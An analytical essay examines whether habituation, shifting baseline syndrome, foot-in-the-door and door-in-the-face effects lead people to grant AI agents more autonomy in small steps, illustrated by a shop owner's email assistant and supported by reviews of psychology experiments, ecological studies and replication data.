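# Habituation, shifting baselines and foot-in-the-door effects in accepting AI autonomy

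## What it means for a grant of autonomy to reset what feels normal

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that can produce text and also take actions, such as sending messages, editing files, running code or spending money. Its autonomy is the range of actions it may take without a person approving each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action. People therefore decide how much autonomy an agent has, and they often add to it in increments, each small compared with what the agent already has.

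Some writers on AI risk worry about where a long series of small steps leads. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes people voluntarily giving AI systems more and more power until the systems control the future. *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same process in its author's own life, through about two hundred small decisions to let software handle something. Each decision was right on its own, but together they amounted to "a transfer I never agreed to as a transfer". Both pieces describe a worry that would need to be stated more narrowly before it could be tested.

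### The claim

Suppose the owner of a small online shop installs an email assistant. At first she only lets it draft replies, which she reads and sends. After a few months she lets it send messages to colleagues by itself, and later to customers. Then the vendor offers a setting that lets it issue refunds.

The claim is that each time the owner accepts more autonomy, the new level becomes her baseline, meaning the level she treats as normal, and she judges the next increase against it rather than against the starting point. So she asks whether refunds are much of a change for an assistant that already writes to customers, rather than whether she wants a drafting aid to pay out her money unsupervised. If so, she should resist the refund setting less at the end of this series than she would have on the first day.

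In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) applied the general idea to legislation, using gun bans and free speech as his cases. He argued that voters give little attention to a change from 0 to A, or from A to B, though a change from 0 straight to E would have got their attention. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog where he later serialised the article, he calls this kind of slope plausible "but far from a certain one".

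Software can lead people to compare each change with the previous one rather than with the starting point. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed routines, with a person approving each new routine after seeing a readable account of what would change. That is a sensible way to catch a mistake in a single change, but a screen that lists only the latest change doesn't show how much has changed since the start.

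The four permissions in the example are also less evenly spaced than they look. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether a person must approve an action depends on how someone designed the system, while whether anyone can undo it depends on the action. The shop can throw away a bad draft, but it can't take back a bad email to a customer. Emailing a customer is the example of an irreversible action in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic. If the owner measured steps by what she can take back, she would see that she took a very large one before refunds came up.

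The claim does not cover permissions that widen without anybody accepting the change or shifting their sense of what is normal. For example, the owner might give the assistant her payment login so that it can look up orders, when the login also allows refunds. The remedy there is a login that only allows lookups. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents and classifies 44 of them as cases where authority had stretched beyond its original purpose.

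### Four hypotheses about the refund step

Several different things could make the owner say yes to refunds too easily, and discussions of drift often run them together.

She may notice less. Habituation is the weakening of a response because a stimulus has been repeated, and not because the senses or muscles are tired, according to the standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes from a 2009 paper by Rankin and colleagues. *Learning in Plants*, a review, reports that habituation develops faster with weak stimuli, spreads to similar ones, fades after a long pause, and is disrupted by a strong new stimulus (dishabituation). If approval prompts work like this, the owner will click through the refund prompt when it looks like the forty prompts before it. Her attention should return if the prompt looks different, or shows a sum of money where no earlier prompt did. Habituation, taken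 strictly, therefore explains careless approval of refunds only where the vendor has made the refund prompt look like all the others.

The opposite of habituation is sensitization, a stronger response to stimuli in general after an intense or harmful one. *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* summarises Groves and Thompson's dual-process theory, in which the two processes compete to determine the final response. An owner whose assistant has just insulted her best customer may start reading everything, including refund prompts.

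The inattention Volokh describes comes instead from the small size of a proposal. People have limited time, so they ignore minor proposals or defer to whoever they usually trust. This can happen with the first request, whereas habituation needs repetition. On this account, the owner will approve refunds without scrutiny if the vendor caps them at five dollars, and might then do the same with a cap of ten.

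Alternatively, she may read the refund prompt with full attention but judge it by a standard that has shifted. This would resemble shifting baseline syndrome, in which people judge change against the conditions they first knew or last remember, and so miss long-run change. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* recounts how the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described it among his own colleagues, with each generation taking the fish stocks at the start of its career as the baseline. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 case studies and concluded that the syndrome is widespread and that younger people tend to hold lower environmental baselines. This research all concerns nature, so applying it to software is an analogy.

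A standard can also move because the range of options has changed. Volokh reports an experiment in which half the subjects chose the mid-level camera when offered two; after the experimenters added a high-end model, 72% chose the mid-level one. On the first day, refunds are the most autonomy the owner can imagine giving the assistant. Once it writes to customers, and the vendor is already advertising a version that renegotiates supplier contracts, refunds are the moderate choice. The moved-standard hypothesis therefore predicts that her answer will depend on what she compares refunds with. If someone shows her the original drafts-only settings and asks about the whole change from there to refunds, she should become more reluctant.

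Volokh's *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* lists a standard objection to this kind of argument, which is that if people can tell A from B now, they should still be able to later. Some people clearly do keep to such distinctions. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, one participant let her agent act freely when ordering takeaway food but had it ask for confirmation at the end, because that was when it spent money. One interview can't show whether she would keep this rule after ten more small increases in autonomy, but it does show her judging by the kind of action rather than by how far it goes beyond the last step.

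The owner may instead feel committed by her earlier consent. In the foot-in-the-door effect, people are more likely to agree to a large request if they first received a small one. She might infer from her own behaviour that she is someone who trusts software, or she might want to act consistently with her earlier consent. Both explanations depend on her having given that consent herself. Suppose she sells the shop, and the buyer takes over an assistant that already writes to customers. If commitment drives acceptance, the assistant's vendor should find it harder to persuade the buyer than the seller to grant more autonomy, because the buyer never agreed to anything. If a moved standard drives it, the buyer should be at least as easy to persuade, because he has never known the shop any other way.

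Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, applies more to what happens after the owner approves automatic refunds than to the approval itself. It predicts that she will resist turning them off more strongly than she wanted them on. It would also affect the original decision if the vendor turned the feature on for a free month and then asked whether she wanted to give it up. Procedure alone may not overcome this resistance. The design in *Making Agents More Consistent* requires no authorization to reduce autonomy, but somebody still has to be willing to go back to answering refund requests by hand.

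### Calibrated trust, the innocent explanation

All of this could look like drift but be calibrated trust, which rises or falls with a system's actual reliability. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibration is the match between that attitude and what the automation can do, and overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities.

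On this account, the owner compares refunds with customer emails because the customer emails are her evidence. If she has read a fair sample of 300 without finding a serious error, she can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1% (a system with a 1% rate would have roughly a 5% chance of producing 300 emails without one, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Her baseline moved because she didn't have this evidence on the first day.

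She can't learn from the 300 emails how the assistant handles money. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person distinguishes between a system's functions when trusting it. An assistant's good record with customer emails gives its owner strong grounds for letting it keep writing them, but weaker grounds for letting it handle refunds. So the two accounts can both be true of the same person, at different steps. Volokh remarks that what some people call good learning, others will call desensitization, which leaves the question of whether any observation could settle which it is.

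If checking falls faster than errors do, that is weak evidence that the owner's sense of what is normal has shifted, unless one also knows what checking and errors cost. Suppose that reading an email costs her 50 cents of her time and always catches the error, and that an error she misses costs her $20. Reading is then worthwhile only while the error rate is above 2.5%. If the rate drops from 3% to 2%, she is right to stop reading altogether, even though errors fell by only a third.

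By the same calculation, if a wrong refund costs $200, checking is worthwhile as long as the error rate is above 0.25%. An owner with calibrated trust who had stopped reading customer emails should therefore start checking again when she lets the AI issue refunds, unless she has evidence that refund errors are rarer than that. A drifting owner would continue not to check. Even calibrated trust can become inaccurate if the owner stops reading the AI's work, because she no longer gets new evidence about the error rate.

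Another test is whether people refuse the same final step when someone proposes it all at once. Refusal wouldn't settle the question, because an owner with calibrated trust would also refuse on the first day, when there is no record to go on. A fair comparison would give two owners the same information about the assistant's reliability, then take one through the increments and offer the other the full package in a single proposal. If the stepwise owner still says yes more often, the steps themselves partly caused the acceptance.

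Another question is whether acceptance falls when reliability falls. Lee and See say trust has poor resolution when large changes in what a system can do produce only small changes in trust. Suppose an update doubles the assistant's error rate. If the owner's trust is calibrated, she will pull permissions back, provided that she sees the errors, whereas if her acceptance has drifted, she will leave the settings as they are. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that people came back to AI tools without needing reliable performance, because a sense of greater agency outweighed the errors. This is evidence against a simple link between reliability and use, but going back to an unreliable tool is reasonable for someone who checks its output, and it is a much smaller step than letting the tool act alone.

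The comparison at equal information seems the strongest of these tests, but everyday data almost never allow it. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent more often let it run without manual approval, and interpreted the gradual rise as accumulating trust. Drift would produce the same rise, although those users also interrupted the agent more often, which fits drift less well.

### Users, developers and regulators

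The shop owner is a user. The developer is the company that builds the assistant, decides that a refund setting should exist and chooses whether it starts switched on. A regulator decides what approval the law requires before software may pay out money. The owner's baseline is her current settings, the developer's is probably its last release, and the regulator's is whatever it has approved before. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines the autonomy an organisation allows as the level of accountability it is willing to assume, which depends on lawyers and insurers as much as on anyone's sense of what is normal.

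Findings about individuals may not apply to institutions. Even if every clerk in an agency has stopped reading the reports, a written rule can still hold each new application to the original safety standard. An institution can also lose its baseline through turnover, without any member's own baseline shifting. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* notes that shifting baseline syndrome can occur within one person's life or across generations, and a department whose staff leave every three years goes through generations quickly. Newcomers who find an existing approval may take it as a sign that somebody had good reasons for it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* describes how people make this inference about laws. They conclude from a rule's existence that its justification is probably sound, and then accept further proposals that rest on the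 same justification.

An institution can gradually give an AI more autonomy even when nobody in it has changed their mind. Say the shop has grown and three managers vote on refunds. The sales manager most wants the assistant to issue refunds alone, but prefers refunds countersigned by a clerk to no automatic refunds. The accountant likes countersigned refunds best and unsupervised ones least. The operations manager would rather have no automatic refunds, but thinks countersigning wastes staff time and, if the assistant must handle refunds, would let it do so alone. If the sales manager proposes unsupervised refunds at the outset, the other two vote it down. If she proposes countersigned refunds first, the accountant supports her and the proposal passes. When she later proposes dropping the countersignature, the operations manager supports her and that passes too.

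The shop ends up with unsupervised refunds even though none of the three managers has changed their views, become less attentive or felt bound by an earlier vote. Volokh calls this pattern multi-peaked preferences, because the operations manager likes both ends better than the middle. The pattern requires some obstacle to going back. Otherwise, the accountant and the operations manager could join up and restore the starting point. Volokh's versions include an obstacle, such as a supermajority rule or money already spent.

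### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments come closest to the comparison at equal information, because researchers can randomly assign people to a gradual or an abrupt path, keep everything else the same, and see whether the path alone changes their answer. But experiments tend to be short, involve little real money, and study people one at a time, so their results apply far more to the shop owner than to a regulator.

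Usage logs cover months of real work and record what people did rather than what they say they would do. However, users choose their own settings and the software usually improves over the same months, so researchers can't separate drift from learning using a log without error rates. Case histories of developers and regulators can show who proposed each step and what they compared it with, which is as close as researchers get to direct evidence of an institution's baseline. But investigators mostly write them after something has gone wrong, and agencies that moved step by step without trouble leave fewer records. Surveys can show whether people who know AI systems well worry about them less, but they must follow the same people over time to show whether familiarity reduced the worry or the least worried people started using the systems first.

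## How a sense of normal moves

Psychologists have agreed since the 1960s on what habituation looks like, though not on why it happens. Richard Thompson and William Spencer listed nine features in 1966. *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008) made few changes to the list and added a tenth feature. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes all ten.

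### Habituation and its opposite

A habituating response usually drops steeply at first and then levels off. It recovers after a pause, though sometimes only partly (spontaneous recovery), and it falls faster with each new round of repetition. Continuing the repetition after the response has reached its lowest level can also delay recovery. The tenth feature, long-term habituation, is that some of these effects last for days or weeks. Suppose the shop owner has stopped reading her assistant's approval prompts and then takes two weeks off. She will probably read some of them when she returns, but stop reading them sooner than she did the first time.

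Habituation is also partly specific to the stimulus. Researchers test this by presenting a new stimulus of the same kind and comparing the responses to the two. Dishabituation, the recovery of a response after a striking interruption, weakens as the interruption is repeated. A vendor who adds a red banner to every prompt should therefore expect the banner to have less effect each week.

Stimulus intensity is the aspect of habituation that matters most when an owner grants an AI a series of permissions. Responses to weak stimuli fade quickly, but responses to very intense ones may not visibly decline. If a large new permission works like an intense stimulus, habituation to small permissions makes the next small one easier to accept but does little to prepare the owner for a large one. Habituation could then lead her to accept much more autonomy only if no single step stood out.

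Three theories have dominated attempts to explain these features. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues favour one by the psychologist Allan Wagner, in which a stimulus has less effect while traces of it remain in short-term memory. They treat the memory of a stimulus as a large set of elements that become active, pass through a refractory stage in which the stimulus can't reactivate them, and slowly return to rest. In their simulation, repeating the stimulus after 32 time steps produces a response about half as large as the first, because about half the elements are still refractory. Almost all the elements have recovered by step 250.

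Wagner's theory explains longer-lasting habituation by another mechanism. The surroundings come to predict the stimulus, which puts part of its memory into the refractory stage before it appears. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be specific to the context in which it developed. If habituation to approval prompts works the same way, an owner who skims them in her inbox may carefully read an identical one in her accounting software.

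Groves and Thompson (1970) set out the dual-process theory in *Habituation*, in which habituation and sensitization develop independently and interact to produce the behaviour. Habituation takes place in the pathway from the stimulus to its response. Sensitization takes place in a separate system that sets the animal's general level of arousal, according to *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*. Sensitization tends to dominate early, so a response may rise before it falls.

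In the simplest model, behaviour is the sum of habituation and sensitization. Suppose a response starts at 100 and ten repetitions reduce it by 60 through habituation. If a weak stimulus adds 5 through sensitization, the response ends at 45, and if a strong one adds 50, it ends at 90. The strong stimulus seems to have caused hardly any habituation, although it caused as much as the weak one. Lecture slides from Florida State University use this reasoning to explain why responses to a 45-volt stimulus seem to habituate less than responses to a 7-volt one. They also explain dishabituation as a burst of added sensitization while the habituation remains.

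Prescott (1998) later reviewed data from vertebrates and invertebrates in *Interactions between Depression and Facilitation within Neural Networks* and concluded that the two processes do not simply add. Stahlman (2011) cites evidence that dishabituation and sensitization rely on different neurochemical mechanisms, which is hard to reconcile with the account in the slides. Still, if both processes run at once, a strong reaction doesn't rule out habituation. An owner who reads every prompt for a month after an alarming mistake may stop as soon as the alarm wears off.

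Habituation can be a reasonable response. *Habituation as optimal filtering* starts from the drawbacks of responding to a stimulus. The plant *Mimosa* closes its leaflets when touched, which interferes with photosynthesis, so it should close them only against real threats. During rain it reopens them, although the drops keep falling. If habituation amounts to an inference that a repeated stimulus is probably harmless, it overlaps with calibrated trust. For the shop owner, the difference is whether she finds out what happened after each approval. If she checks the results of forty approvals, she learns something about the assistant. If she never checks, she learns very little but would presumably habituate to the prompts just the same.

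### A baseline that chases the current level

Habituation explains a weaker reaction, but not a changed standard. The closest psychological theory of a changed standard is adaptation-level theory, which Harry Helson developed in the mid-twentieth century. Helson held that people judge a stimulus against a weighted average of the stimuli they have met, so the same weight feels heavier after a series of light ones than after a series of heavy ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *A Cognitive Model of Individual Well-Being*, formalised a similar idea for well-being. In their model, people compare each payoff with an aspiration level, which is a linear function of past payoffs. They add that other people's results also affect aspirations. The owner's baseline might therefore move because competing shops already let software issue refunds.

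A small model shows when a moving standard would produce drift. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let x be the assistant's level of autonomy and b the owner's baseline, both starting at 0. Each period the vendor proposes a higher level, and she refuses if it lies more than 2 above b. If she accepts, x rises to the new level. Before the next proposal, b moves a fraction a of the way towards x. When every proposal adds 1, the gap she faces is whatever remains of the last gap plus the new step:

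next gap = (1 − a) × last gap + 1

The gap starts at 1 and tends to 1/a. If a = 0.5, the gap runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2 without exceeding it, so she accepts every proposal. After eight proposals she is at level 8, although she would have refused a single jump from 0 to 8. If a = 0.2, the gap runs 1, 1.8, 2.44, and she refuses the third step.

With steps of size s, the gap approaches s/a, so she accepts every step as long as s/a does not exceed her threshold. Drift therefore requires steps that are small relative to the speed of adaptation. The slower owner, with a = 0.2, would accept steps of 0.4 indefinitely and reach level 8 after twenty of them.

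Her refusal of the third full-sized step doesn't last, either. Her baseline keeps moving towards level 2 after she says no, and if the vendor repeats the proposal two periods later, the gap has shrunk to 1.92 and she accepts. Waiting doesn't help a vendor who wants to jump straight from 0 to 8, because her baseline is already at 0 and stays there.

The model leaves out everything that calibrated trust depends on, because b moves with time whatever the assistant does at its new level. One way to test this is for the owner to let the assistant write to customers just before a month in which it hardly writes to anyone. At the end of the month, she should be more willing to allow refunds if she adapts to the setting itself, but not if she learns from results. In the model, she also cares only about distance from her baseline. Someone with a fixed rule, like the woman in *A Life of Its Own* who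 had her agent ask for confirmation before it spent money, has a limit that small steps don't change.

### Shifting baselines in nature

Daniel Pauly's 1995 essay applied the idea of a moving standard to a whole profession, fisheries science. If each generation of scientists accepts a lower baseline, they may underestimate the total decline in fish stocks and set recovery targets too low. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* describes a similar case at Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee set restoration objectives there using data from the previous ten years, although historical records showed changes going back two centuries.

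*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* credits the idea of generational amnesia to the psychologist Peter Kahn and Stephen Kellert, and the idea of personal amnesia to Papworth and colleagues (2009). In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what older people saw. In personal amnesia, as the paper defines it, people who lived through different conditions come to believe that the past was like the present.

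Demonstrating generational or personal amnesia requires independent evidence that conditions changed, and evidence that people's perceptions don't match the change. If an old fisherman remembers bigger catches than a young one does, his memory alone isn't enough, because he may be exaggerating. If catch records confirm his memory, the young man's lower baseline is evidence of generational amnesia. If the old man insists that catches were always small, but the records show that they used to be bigger, the amnesia is personal.

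Much of the evidence falls short of this standard. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* found signs of the syndrome, usually anecdotal, in 54% of 84 articles. About 37% offered no evidence, generally because they hadn't considered information about the state of the environment. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) said there was still little empirical evidence and added some from the UK. The 73 case studies that Soga and Gaston later collected make the syndrome look common, but they don't show how fast a baseline moves.

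Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people's sense of normal weather shifts. They used 2.18 billion tweets posted by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the tweets containing weather words and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year. Some counties and seasons had since warmed or cooled more than others, so the researchers could test whether people who had recently experienced unusual temperatures still commented on them. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

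In the coldest quarter of the data, people tweeted more about the weather when a week was 3°C colder than the reference. The extra comment disappeared once a county had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. Humid heat became unremarkable even faster, although that estimate is less precise. From the results for cold weather, the researchers derived a baseline for each year y:

baseline(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

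Here T is the temperature anomaly in a given year. The weights w add up to 1 and are largest for anomalies two to four years back. This is a running average much like Helson's, except that the weights come from data.

To test whether people had stopped commenting because the cold no longer bothered them, the researchers scored the mood of tweets that contained no weather words. Unusual cold and humid heat made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on weather that still made them feel worse. A study of AI users could copy this design by separately measuring how often people mention a system's errors and how much harm the errors still cause them. If the mentions fall but the harm doesn't, improved reliability can't explain the drop.

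But what people post is a poor guide to what they would accept. Someone might not post about a fifth cold winter because it is no longer news, yet still hate it. Moore and colleagues link their baseline to belief in climate change only in a preliminary analysis, and they suggest that storms and floods may be harder to normalise than average temperatures. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* fits that suggestion. In a survey of 1,605 people, those who experienced more record-breaking hot days in 2022 reported a greater increase in excessive heat over earlier years.

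### From years to months

If temperatures rise steadily, a baseline formed from the weather of two to eight years ago lags by two to eight years' worth of warming. The lag in the model above is 1/a, so for the weather result a would be between an eighth and a half per year. An owner who adapted to software at even the fastest of these speeds would refuse the third step if her vendor proposed one every month. With a threshold of 5 instead of 2, she would refuse the sixth. To keep accepting monthly steps at the original threshold, she would have to close half the gap every month.

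That seems to count against the idea that baselines drift within months, but calendar time may be the wrong measure. People judge the weather by the time of year, so five years of unusual cold at the end of March amount to only five encounters. The owner may see five customer emails in one morning. If baselines move with the number of encounters, months are more than enough. No result from weather or fisheries can settle this, because in both cases the number of encounters rises with the time elapsed.

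Staff turnover fits the same model. Suppose nobody in a department ever adapts, but every year a third of the staff leave and their replacements treat the current level as normal. The department's average baseline then moves a third of the way to the current level each year, as if a were 1/3. Similarly, when a product's user base doubles in a year, half its users are new and treat the current level as normal. The average can hide the views of the remaining veterans, who object as strongly as ever, and the outcome depends on whether anyone asks them.

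The analogy with generations is weaker in one respect. A young fisherman has no other sea to compare with his own, but a new employee may come from a company that lets its AI do much less, and a new user may compare the assistant with the human clerk it replaced. Organisations also keep written records. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a study of 44 professionals and volunteers in bird conservation, notes that earlier case studies suggested the syndrome may not occur in management. But records help only if people use them. The committee at Dogger Bank set its objectives from ten years of data, although much older records existed.

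Software does make the standard of proof easier to meet, because a settings log shows what the owner allowed her assistant to do on any date. A researcher can ask her what it was allowed to do a year ago and check her answer against the log. If she says that it has always written to customers, but the log shows that it only drafted replies until March, she has personal amnesia in the strict sense. To test for generational amnesia, a researcher could ask people who joined in different years what level of autonomy they consider normal and compare their answers with the defaults they first encountered.

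## Foot-in-the-door experiments and their replications

The foot-in-the-door effect starts with an earlier request, unlike a shifting baseline, which people can inherit without agreeing to anything. The Stanford psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the effect in *Compliance without pressure* (1966). Most later experiments follow their design, in which researchers make a small request, then a large one, and compare answers to the large request with those of people who heard only that one.

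### The soap survey and the billboard

Freedman and Fraser's first experiment used 156 women in Palo Alto, California, chosen at random from the telephone directory. A caller from the "California Consumers' Group" asked some of them to answer a few questions about household soaps, and put the questions to those who agreed. A much larger request followed three days later, to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify everything in it. Of the women who had first heard the soap request, 52.8% agreed to the larger one, compared with 22% of those who heard only the larger request.

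To test whether women were just more willing to admit an organisation they had heard of, the caller described the organisation to another group without asking for anything, and 27.8% of them later accepted the visit. He asked a fourth group for the interview but told the women who agreed that he was only lining up respondents, and 33.3% of the whole group later accepted the visit.

These percentages correspond to 19, 8, 10 and 12 women out of 36. Neither of the two extra groups differed reliably from the women who heard only the large request. A gap as large as the one between 19 and 12 would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the results are only weak evidence that people have to carry out the small request and that agreeing to it has little effect by itself.

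In the second experiment, researchers went door to door and asked residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition. The sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know which request each resident had heard, asked to put a safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. This sign was badly lettered and large enough to hide most of the house.

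| First request | People | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
| Small safe-driving sign | 25 | 76.0% |
| Safe-driving petition | 23 | 47.8% |
| Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 21 | 47.6% |
| "Keep California Beautiful" petition | 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 24 | 16.7% |

The petition about California's beauty is more informative about drift than the better-known 76% result. The second request to those residents came from a different person and involved a different cause and task, yet they agreed nearly three times as often as people who had received no first request. They had learned nothing about whether the second visitor was reliable, so calibrated trust poorly explains the difference.

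Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks rather than individual homes to each condition. Neighbours talk to each other and share the same traffic, so the 112 residents amount to fewer than 112 independent observations, and the percentages are less certain than they look.

### Counting the people who refused

Both experiments counted everyone who heard the small request, whether or not they agreed to it. *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the 1966 paper on Macmillan Learning's blog for psychology teachers, points out that this fits poorly with the usual description of the effect as agreement leading to more agreement.

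Counting everyone, including those who refused the small request, preserves the random assignment. People who agree to a small request are probably more agreeable to begin with, so if the researchers had dropped the refusers, they would have compared agreeable people with a mixture. But with the refusers included, the result measures the effect of being asked rather than the effect of having consented.

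For the soap survey, the effect of consenting can be estimated from the effect of being asked. About two thirds of the women agreed to the survey, and none of those who refused it later accepted the visit. All 19 women who accepted the visit were therefore among the roughly 24 who had agreed to the survey, an acceptance rate of 79%. The control group's rate of 22% is not directly comparable, because that group included women who would have refused a survey. If those women would also have refused the visit, the control group's 8 acceptances came from about 24 women too, a rate of 33%. On that assumption, consenting to the survey raised acceptance of the visit by 46 percentage points among the women who consented, while being asked raised it by 31 points among all the women who were asked.

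Such a calculation isn't possible for the billboard experiment. Freedman and Fraser reported that the groups agreed to the small requests at similar rates, but not what the rates were. Some secondary sources report that nearly everyone agreed, but Macmillan Learning could find no basis for this in the paper. The missing rates matter because, if the effect depends on prior consent, only people who took the small sign should have become readier to accept the large one. If the people who refused it also became readier, perhaps because the visit left them thinking about dangerous drivers, then something other than consent was at work. The published figures are consistent with both explanations.

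A later experiment also weakens the link between the foot-in-the-door effect and consent, because people tried to meet the first request but couldn't. Dariusz Dolinski (2000) had a young man stop passers-by in a Polish city and ask the way to a street that did not exist. People thought about it and said they didn't know. A hundred metres further on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag for a few minutes, and 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people the man hadn't stopped.

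The same selection problem would arise with software. Suppose a vendor finds that shop owners who let the assistant write to customers are three times as likely as other owners to let it issue refunds. That would not show that the first permission led to the second, because owners who like automation would allow both. To test that, the vendor would have to choose at random which owners to ask about customer emails, then count everyone it asked, including those who said no.

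### How large the effect is

Several meta-analyses have since pooled the results of these experiments. Beaman and colleagues (1983) found a weak but replicable effect, though nearly half of the studies showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986), Burger (1999) and Pascual and Guéguen (2005) also found modest effects on average. On a scale from 0 (no relation between the first request and the later answer) to 1 (a perfect relation), the average effects in this literature are roughly 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.32 for the soap survey and 0.59 for the small safe-driving sign.

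An effect of 0.15 would raise acceptance from 22% to about 35%. If the foot-in-the-door effect were that strong among shop owners, about thirteen of every hundred asked about refunds would say yes because of the earlier request. That would help a vendor, but most of the hundred would give the same answer with or without it.

The original results look less strange given the size of the groups. With 36 people in each group and 8 acceptances among the controls, at least 16 people in the other group must accept for the difference to pass the usual test of statistical significance, a gap of 22 percentage points. If the true gap is 13 points, an experiment of this size would reach significance less than a quarter of the time, and only when it overestimates the gap. About one time in nine, the result would point in the wrong direction. Small experiments on a small but real effect would therefore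 produce roughly the mixture that Beaman and colleagues found, with many null results and some reversals.

The soap survey result is compatible with a small effect. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 9 to 52 points. The interval for the small safe-driving sign runs from about 37 to 82 points, which is hard to reconcile with a 13-point effect. But that result was the largest of four, and the largest of several noisy results usually overstates the true effect.

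Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones, would also make the averages too high. It is unlikely to account for the whole effect, because many failures were published. For example, three experiments on recruiting blood donors found no foot-in-the-door effect on what people said they would do or on what they did. These included a second experiment that the researchers designed to resemble other foot-in-the-door studies more closely, by telephoning people and first asking them to answer questions. Still, nobody knows how many other failures went unpublished, so it seems safer to treat the pooled averages as an upper estimate.

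### Poland and Ukraine

Małgorzata Gamian-Wilk and Dariusz Dolinski repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine, in 2003 and again in 2013. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* they report that the small request worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland. By 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. People had also become less willing to comply over the decade. They also report that no later study has found an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

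Three of the four attempts failed to replicate the effect, but a result that misses statistical significance can still be compatible with a small effect. Detecting a rise from 22% to 35% four times out of five takes about 185 people in each group. The success in Ukraine and the failure in Poland might even reflect the same small effect and differ only by chance.

The request is also dated. Macmillan Learning questions whether any woman today would let five or six strange men into her home for two hours because of a phone call. If nearly everyone refuses, a first request can make little difference, and the experiment would find no effect even if the psychology hadn't changed. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski attribute their results to the procedure's high ecological validity (its closeness to real life). The results of such a procedure presumably change as everyday life does.

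A large preregistered experiment, in which the researchers publish their plan and sample size before collecting data, would settle much of this. There doesn't seem to be a well-known one for the foot-in-the-door effect, which is surprising because the procedure is cheap to run. Until someone runs one, the evidence supports little more than the conclusion that the effect is probably real and small.

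### Asking for too much first

The door-in-the-face technique, which works in the opposite direction, has replicated better. The requester first asks for something so large that nearly everyone refuses, then makes the smaller request he wanted granted all along. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to work unpaid as counsellors to young offenders for two years and, after they refused, asked them to take a group to the zoo for two hours. In the first experiment, half agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 17% of students who were asked only about the trip.

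Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the procedure in Germany. They approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, their account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Compliance was about as high as 45 years earlier. People who had turned down the extreme request agreed more often than those who heard only the target request or who had first heard a different request of similar size. The last comparison shows that being asked twice isn't enough to produce the effect. This successful replication is the only one listed in the FORRT replication atlas entry *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, so the contrast with foot-in-the-door shouldn't be overstated. Pascual and Guéguen's meta-analysis found the two techniques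 about equally effective.

This means a vendor doesn't have to increase its requests to the shop owner gradually. It could propose that the assistant handle refunds, supplier contracts and payroll by itself, then offer refunds under $50 as a compromise when she says no. In the moving-baseline model, her refusal doesn't help the vendor, because neither the assistant's autonomy nor her baseline has changed. If she accepts the compromise anyway, a moving baseline can't be the whole explanation of how people come to grant autonomy.

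Cialdini and colleagues explained the effect by reciprocity. When a requester makes a concession, people feel they owe one in return. This explanation requires the same person to make both requests, and in the 1975 experiments the effect vanished when someone else made the smaller one. Volokh's camera example offers a rival explanation, that refunds look moderate beside payroll no matter who brings up payroll. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by having one vendor make the extravagant proposal and a competitor make the modest one.

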